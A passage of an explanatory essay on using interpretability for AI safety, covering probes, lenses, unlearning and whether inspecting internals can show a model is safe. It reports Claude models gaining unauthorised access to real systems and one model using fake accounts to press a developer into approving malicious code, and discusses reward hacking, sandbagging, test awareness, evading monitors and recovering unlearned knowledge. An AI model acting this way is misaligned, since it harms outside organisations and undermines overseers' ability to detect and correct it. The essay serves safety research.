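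Confirming that a model suspects a test without saying so is harder, because nobody can observe its beliefs directly. The descriptions mentioned such suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, as expected if they track it. Steering against suspicion that a model expresses in writing, as with Sonnet 4.5, solves only part of the problem. A method that detects unspoken suspicion can warn developers that a good test result may be misleading.

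The J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs, is a simpler way to find unspoken concepts. Its full name is the Jacobian lens, because it relies on the Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in a later vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. For an activation vector h,

word scores ≈ U J h

Here J is the average Jacobian, and U is the model's final matrix, which turns a vector into a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to h, ignoring what the later layers would do to it. If a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" at an intermediate layer, even if the model outputs only "Austin".

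In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, their improved version of the lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. This could help with models that solve problems without writing out their steps. The lens shows which concepts are present at each layer, but researchers would need other experiments to learn how the model got from one to the next.

### Investigating real incidents

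Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines misbehaviour that harmed people outside the company. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

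Anthropic found all four incidents by searching text. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed some transcripts where the model also had internet access. The company found the fourth when it checked those. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Reading the models' activations would have meant running them again on hundreds of millions of transcripts, which would have taken far more computing power, and the models' actions were already visible in the text.

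In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

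A model's internals become relevant when investigators ask why it acted as it did, as Lindsey's team did in both investigations. One model might attack a server because it believes everything is simulated, while another might know the server is real and attack it anyway. Both could issue the same commands, and the second could write "this is only a simulation" as an excuse. The first needs better information about its surroundings, while the second has a more serious fault.

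Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a broad diagnosis before the company had finished its detailed analysis. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards. Text was enough to find the incidents and suggest what kind of fault was involved, so interpretability is likely to be most useful in investigations like these for distinguishing between explanations that fit the same transcript.

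XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of being tested. Testers could investigate this by suppressing that awareness, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, and checking whether the newer models then behave worse.

### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

Monitoring has probably been the most widely used application so far, and it relies on one of the simplest tools. A probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

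score = w · h + b

A high score means the property is probably present. The main model has already computed h, so a probe adds only about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token when h has 4,096 numbers. A separate language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion operations to read the same token.

According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, probes can now detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards well enough for commercial use, and they cost orders of magnitude less than language-model classifiers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first check, then run a more expensive classifier on the conversations the probes flag. If, hypothetically, a probe flagged 2% of conversations, the company would not have to run the expensive classifier on the other 98%.

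Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Goodfire trained probes to detect this behaviour as it happens. The probes are faster than having another AI model read the transcripts for cheating, and would cost much less across a whole training run. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a comparison by an outside group would be useful.

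Training such a probe requires labelled examples but no understanding of how the network works. Many researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would do better. In 2024, Anthropic built classifiers for text about biological weapons and found that the autoencoders' features helped in a few situations. But the features made the system considerably more complicated, and Anthropic thought plain activations might be preferable where accuracy mattered most.

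In 2025, the DeepMind team tested the idea more strictly. It expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar text than a plain probe, which can learn to rely on incidental properties of its training examples, such as length or format. A feature for harmful requests should mean the same thing in any text. The team trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent in users' messages, then tested them on messages unlike those in the training set.

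The plain probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar messages. A probe limited to a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar messages but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A plain probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the dictionary had evidently lost some of the information that mattered.

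A developer who has examples of what to look for therefore has little reason to train a dictionary first. For a new kind of harm with no examples yet, neurons chosen by their descriptions could be a reasonable first detector. The neurons Shone and Dunlap chose this way generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not trained classifiers, so a developer could switch to a probe after collecting enough examples.

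### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Shone and Dunlap used the same neurons to examine unlearning, a safety method that developers might otherwise trust too much. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest. Developers usually test it by asking the model questions. If a model that could answer questions about hacking now scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing, they may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

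Shone and Dunlap used 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity to test 23 models that had undergone unlearning. According to the news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), they first let each model choose A, B, C or D. They then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

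This test uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, so it doesn't need interpretability. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without examining models' internals. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that they had supposedly forgotten, then asked about other facts that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on those other facts recovered to 88% of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes how changed questions and strategic prompts brought out information that standard tests had suggested was gone. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, recovered such facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

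Shone and Dunlap looked inside the models and found two main mechanisms that hid the knowledge. Some unlearning methods seem to create something like a backdoor, triggered by text about cybersecurity. When the model reads such text, its internal computation goes wrong and it can't use what it knows. The methods that look most successful on the usual test work this way.

With other methods, the model appears to work out the answer in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. In four of these methods, training increased the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, mostly by 3-fold to 50-fold, and by up to several hundred-fold in one method.

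The researchers tested these explanations by undoing the changes. Two other unlearning methods had shifted the models' activations in the same direction whenever a cybersecurity question appeared. After the researchers removed that direction, the models ranked the right answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour brought back some of the missing answers.

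Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to reverse-engineering, because the researchers identified a mechanism and predicted what would happen when they reversed it. But they explained only what unlearning had changed, and didn't have to work out how the models store or use most of their knowledge about hacking.

The explanation has practical value that the outside tests lack. A hidden answer may be safe enough when a company controls the model and users can only send it messages. If the company releases the weights, an attacker may need to change only a few dozen neurons or remove one direction to recover the answer. Developers can now check for these weaknesses before they rely on an unlearning method.

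Removing the knowledge completely would be harder. Shone and Dunlap examined 18 ordinary facts, and for 15 of them, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. When they altered the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Many neurons also help the model recall both harmful and harmless knowledge. For example, a developer who deletes the "John" neuron to prevent hacking may also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

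## Could knowledge of a model's internals show that it is safe?

In nearly all the cases so far, researchers looked inside a model to find or explain a fault. Developers about to release a model want to know that it has no serious faults, which is harder to establish.

Testing can prove that a model sometimes deceives people, by finding one clear example, but it can't prove that the model never does. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be almost one in every thousand conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million such tests, and a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have nearly 100 failures a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble ordinary use and the model doesn't behave differently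 when it recognises them.

Looking inside a model might avoid this problem, because the same weights produce every answer. Amodei hoped that it would let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has. Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for such general assurances. It thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but bad at producing complete or precise results. In December 2025 the team described its aim in investigations as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", meaning that it wants enough evidence to say why a model did one particular thing.

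### Listing every feature

The most direct route to a general assurance is the plan that Segerie criticised, which is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. People call this enumerative safety. It would take three steps:

1. Find every feature, or every neuron if researchers work with neurons directly.
2. Work out what each one does, including on rare kinds of text.
3. Check that none of them is dangerous, either alone or in combination with others.

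The list has to be nearly complete because the dangerous feature could be one of those left out.

Even a small gap in understanding can leave many parts of a model unexplained. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood. According to its published dimensions, the model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each. Each neuron has two poles, which makes 3,276,800 poles in total, so about 66,000 to 131,000 would be not yet understood.

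A person who spent an hour on each of these poles would need 33 to 66 working years. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and at that rate AI could examine them all for $26,000 to $223,000. A bigger obstacle than money is that current methods failed to explain these poles, so a second attempt with similar methods might fail too.

Most of them are probably harmless, but they would make a guarantee harder to give. If they are spread evenly through the network, a circuit of 200 poles would contain four to eight of them on average, and the chance that it contained none would be less than 2%. Researchers could still have a good idea of what such a circuit does, but could seldom say they understood every part of it.

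The same arithmetic also shows that a large mechanism would be hard to hide completely. If a dangerous behaviour used ten poles chosen at random, the chance that all ten fell within the unexplained 4% would be about one in 100 trillion, so an auditor would almost certainly be able to read some of the mechanism. But the unexplained poles may not be random. Researchers are most likely to misunderstand a neuron that matters only on rare text, and a dangerous behaviour may be equally rare. The auditor would also have to recognise the danger from the parts they could read, and Segerie's example of a feature for guns shows why that is difficult.

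Cammarata offers his percentages as a broad indication of the kind of network researchers are dealing with, not as proof that a model is safe, and he warns against relying on them too heavily. They also leave out the attention heads, of which Qwen3-32B has 4,096.

Chris Olah was more hopeful about complete coverage, according to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which Hubinger cautioned was his own interpretation after long discussions with Olah. Olah thought people could in effect translate a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Producing it would take a great deal of effort, perhaps including inspecting every neuron.

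He also expected the task to become easier for a while as models improved. He thought very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts properly. More capable models would then form clearer concepts, up to about human level. Beyond that, their concepts might still be crisp but unfamiliar to people. The readable version of InceptionV1 fits quite well with his view that more capable models form clearer concepts, although Cammarata improved its architecture without making it larger.

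People may still be able to understand some unfamiliar concepts. Nanda described to 80,000 Hours an encouraging case in which researchers taught chess grandmasters a concept that the program AlphaZero had developed by itself, using chess problems that AlphaZero could solve and the grandmasters couldn't. The grandmasters felt they had learned something new. Nanda knows of no other example of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a model, and says it was difficult even in chess. Hubinger suggested that AI assistance could help people understand concepts they couldn't understand alone. Any assurance that the model is safe would then depend on the assistant as well.

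### Inputs that nobody has tried

A complete list would be only as good as its descriptions, which researchers test on a sample of text. testingthewaters raises this concern about Goodfire's results. An explanation is valuable if it predicts what a model will do in new situations, so the researchers' choice of prompts and documents matters a great deal. testingthewaters suggests a simple test, which is whether people learn more from the explanation than they could from reading the prompt. For example, if the prompt is about Denver, people can guess that the answer may mention Colorado without knowing that the model has a Colorado neuron.

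A sample can cover only a tiny part of what a model might receive. Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which can form more than 10⁵¹ sequences of ten tokens. A collection of 10 billion tokens, like the one that Tigges and colleagues used for comparison, contains at most 10 billion such sequences. Most of the sequences it leaves out are nonsense, but attackers can still use them.

Besides gibberish and jailbreaks, testingthewaters wants results for glitch tokens, which make a model behave strangely, and for documents that developers emphasise in training, such as a model's constitution. Another suggestion is to invent a random environment, show the model some recent observations from it, and ask it to predict the next one. The model couldn't have memorised the answer, so researchers would learn whether their account of its neurons still holds when it has to work out a new pattern.

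An explanation can cover inputs that researchers haven't tested if they derive it from the network's weights, as in the account of modular addition and the proofs for other tiny networks. For large models, however, researchers mostly describe a neuron from examples that activate it, so they lose much of this advantage. They can recover some of it by having AI agents search for text that contradicts the description. Finding none in a thorough search is better evidence for the description than finding none in a random sample, but how much better depends on the agents' skill.

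Any assurance also applies only to the weights that someone examined. In an online discussion about models that keep learning while people use them, Nanda expected interpretability tools to keep working unless the extra training used a sizeable fraction of the computing power used for the original training. In that case, he thought companies could afford to update the tools. That seems reasonable for a probe or a dictionary, but having agents re-examine all 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B would cost $1.3 million to $5.6 million each time, at the prices above.

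### Why Nanda expects interpretability to miss deception

Nanda used to think that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. He reasoned that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal computation would be much harder to fake. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had changed his mind. He still agrees that black-box methods have deep flaws, but he thinks people who use this argument forget to ask whether interpretability has equally deep flaws.

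By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Some of his reasons for thinking this out of reach are the obstacles that later led his team to change course, such as superposition and the errors in sparse autoencoders. Others would remain even with better tools:

- Nobody has a correct answer to compare an explanation with, so researchers have to rely on imperfect measures of progress.
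- Nobody knows how much of a model people must understand before they can rule out deception. It could be 90%, 99% or 99.99%.
- Work on large models will probably need a lot of AI labour, which is another source of error.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that people's tools can't read it.

Nanda guesses that deception would be in the readable part of a network, but he can't be sure. He told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either. He compared such a guarantee to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

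Nanda isn't very confident in this forecast about research. In particular, he finds it hard to predict what a huge number of AIs doing research could achieve. He thinks it reasonably likely that they will exist before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They could inspect every feature in detail, although he suspects that they would do more good by working on other ways to supervise AI.

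### What another layer of defence is worth

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Other layers could include having an AI read a model's written reasoning, setting traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and questioning many copies of a model separately to see whether their answers agree. A new layer can be useful even if it is less accurate than the existing ones, as long as it catches failures they miss.

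A less accurate probe can be the better addition to an AI reviewer if it catches more of what the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions and a probe misses 40. If they fail independently, only 4 will get past both. A different probe might miss just 15, but if those include all 10 that the reviewer misses, adding it catches no more harmful actions.

By the same reasoning, three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss one in a thousand, which is Nanda's 99.9%. Independence is a fair assumption for ordinary mistakes, but not for a model trying to evade detection, which will look for actions that all three miss. Layering safeguards should therefore help most with early powerful systems, which may be dangerous but not clever enough to find every gap. Nanda thinks this benefit alone justifies the investment.

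Readers of Nanda's argument debated this by comparing it to chess. Even a superhuman chess program can lose to a good player if it starts without its queen, so enough safeguards might let people defeat an AI system much smarter than they are. But a program called LeelaQueenOdds, trained specifically to play without its queen, reportedly performs at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limits, which is good enough to beat most players. A superintelligence could likewise prepare for the safeguards it expected, and unlike a chess program it could break the rules. The participants agreed that a large enough advantage would be decisive, but nobody could say how large it must be.

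Today's probes leave a similar uncertainty. In the DeepMind team's comparison with sparse autoencoders, a plain probe detected harmful intent 99.9% of the time. When Wiblin asked about this, Nanda said that it was technically true but less impressive than it sounded. The probe detected harmful requests from users, not harmful intentions in the model. It worked because a model that falls for a jailbreak still represents the request as harmful, even though it helps. Nanda was excited by this result, but pointed out that attackers had had little chance to try to fool such probes. The 99.9% therefore applies to the jailbreaks in the test, and people who knew about the probe might fool it much more often.

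Developers can at least estimate what a clean inspection is worth. In the audits by Shone and Dunlap, the set of tools with neuron readings found 75% of the hidden behaviours. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their model has such a behaviour, and that an audit catches it 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, then

chance of a hidden behaviour = (0.20 × 0.25) ÷ (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 6%

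That is a useful reduction, but a 6% risk of a serious fault is still too high to call a model safe. The true figure could also be higher, because the researchers planted the faults themselves, and auditors may find fewer than 75% of faults that arise naturally. Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of interpretability, since safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. An inspection could do harm if a clean result persuaded a company to drop other precautions.

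### Could partial understanding still be enough?

One reply to Nanda is that developers could run only the part of a model they understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could build a new system from that part and leave out the rest, along with anything dangerous it might contain. The new system might be good enough to do useful research or to supervise the original.

A researcher answered that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that people had tried to explain. Nanda accepted the idea in principle but had other doubts. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features. Many rules of thumb might also combine to produce something unexpected, even if each made sense alone. He mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%. The damage that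 an autoencoder did to GPT-4's predictions suggests that a shortfall could have serious consequences.

Another reader thought that developers need much less than a guarantee. On this view, a fairly well-aligned model will either help people make its successor more aligned or secretly protect its current goals. Developers only have to find out which, by checking whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. This would be far easier than listing every feature. But measured deception would also fall if each new model got better at hiding it, so developers would need independent evidence that their detector still worked.

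Nanda sees some hope in building confidence in AI systems one generation at a time. If developers can be fairly confident that an early system isn't sabotaging them, it may help them become more confident about the next one. He isn't sure this would work, but he doesn't think it is bound to fail.

Another reply is that someone who examines both a model's outputs and its internals has more information than someone who sees only the outputs. This is a strong argument for using interpretability, but it doesn't show that the additional information would be enough to establish that the model is safe.

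The balance between interpretability and black-box methods has also shifted since 2025. At that time, Nanda thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. A researcher in AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) replied that those systems might well reason in a form people can't read. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes that worry more pressing.

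### Six parts of the alignment problem

Deception is also only one way a system can go wrong. A model could harm people while believing that it was helping them, and even a perfect lie detector would not detect this. Aligning an AI system involves several tasks, and knowledge of its internals helps with some much more than others.

| Part of the problem | What knowledge of internals can add | What it cannot supply |
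|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a system should value | Evidence about whether models have anything like stable goals or beliefs | A choice between people's conflicting values |
| Training it to have those values | Feedback on how it reaches its answers | A guarantee that it won't learn to look good on the inside |
| Predicting how training generalises | A comparison of the model before and after training | Certainty about situations unlike any studied so far |
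| Detecting failure | Cheap monitors and unexpected leads | Proof that nothing is left to find |
| Correcting failure | The likely cause, and a check on whether a fix removed the fault or hid it | Assurance that the fix did no damage elsewhere |
| Getting institutions to act | Evidence about whether a harmful act was deliberate | The authority or the will to act |

Interpretability contributes least to questions about values, because facts about a network can't settle what people ought to want from it. It can still make those questions clearer. Google DeepMind's team notes that people borrow words such as "goal" and "belief" from human psychology without knowing how well they fit models. Researchers have investigated, for instance, whether a model really believes a false fact after training on documents that assert it.

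Olah had an idea, called "microscope AI," that would avoid giving a system goals at all. Developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, rather than build an agent that acts in the world. Hubinger explains the idea by contrasting Google Translate, which produces translations, with a tool that would show people everything Google Translate has implicitly learned about language. The chess lessons from AlphaZero are a small example of the same approach. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, so he placed most of his hope in other approaches.

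**Training.** Olah and his co-authors hoped that people could give models feedback on their internal processes, much as a teacher grades students' reasoning as well as their answers, but warned that a model might learn to fool them. Google DeepMind's team describes two more limited methods. In one, researchers delete the directions for an unwanted concept while they train the model further, so that it must learn a solution without that concept. In the other, they add an unwanted tendency during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to develop the tendency itself, and remove what they added afterwards.

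The team expects any such method to fail under enough training pressure. It is most hopeful about gently pushing a model towards one of two solutions that the model could learn almost equally easily. Developers would also have to change their training software considerably, and better training data might work just as well. Other groups are trying related ideas. In February 2026, Goodfire published work on using a model's features as training rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

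Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour much more widely. For instance, a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour may become broadly misaligned. Google DeepMind's team proposes a demanding test of whether researchers understand this kind of generalisation. Researchers would have to change what the model learns without changing the training data or the loss, perhaps to keep the bad behaviour narrow. Success would show that they have some control over generalisation, but only for the kinds of training they had tried.

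According to Hubinger, Olah considered auditing the most important use of interpretability because developers who find that a model has learned the wrong thing can discard it and start again before anyone uses it. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the change without seeing the network's mistakes. Hubinger added that auditing gives developers this second chance only if the model does not actively deceive the interpretability tools.

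Google DeepMind's team also hopes to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly at a task. Developers who miss it could underestimate a model's abilities and choose safeguards that are too weak. Interpretability can also help show whether the correction of a known fault has worked, as it did for unlearning, but someone still has to decide whether the corrected model is good enough to release.

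A company or government may need strong evidence before it will delay a valuable product. Google DeepMind's team thinks that investigating incidents, such as a model putting a security hole into important code, could provide that evidence. The team says it would also be useful to people who want to slow or pause AI development.

The researcher on AI control doubts that evidence from inside a model will convince many people if the model hasn't visibly misbehaved. Another commenter imagined a model that activates concepts from advanced bioengineering while it writes a cake recipe. Such a finding would justify an investigation, but an official would have to trust that the researchers had labelled the concepts correctly. The evidence would be much stronger if the researchers used it to predict a harmful action and then showed the model taking that action.

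Olah also expected interpretability to have a slower effect on institutions. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have seen an engineer calculate the loads, they will notice when nobody has done the calculation. If developers routinely explained parts of their models, customers and regulators might likewise begin to ask about the parts nobody could explain.
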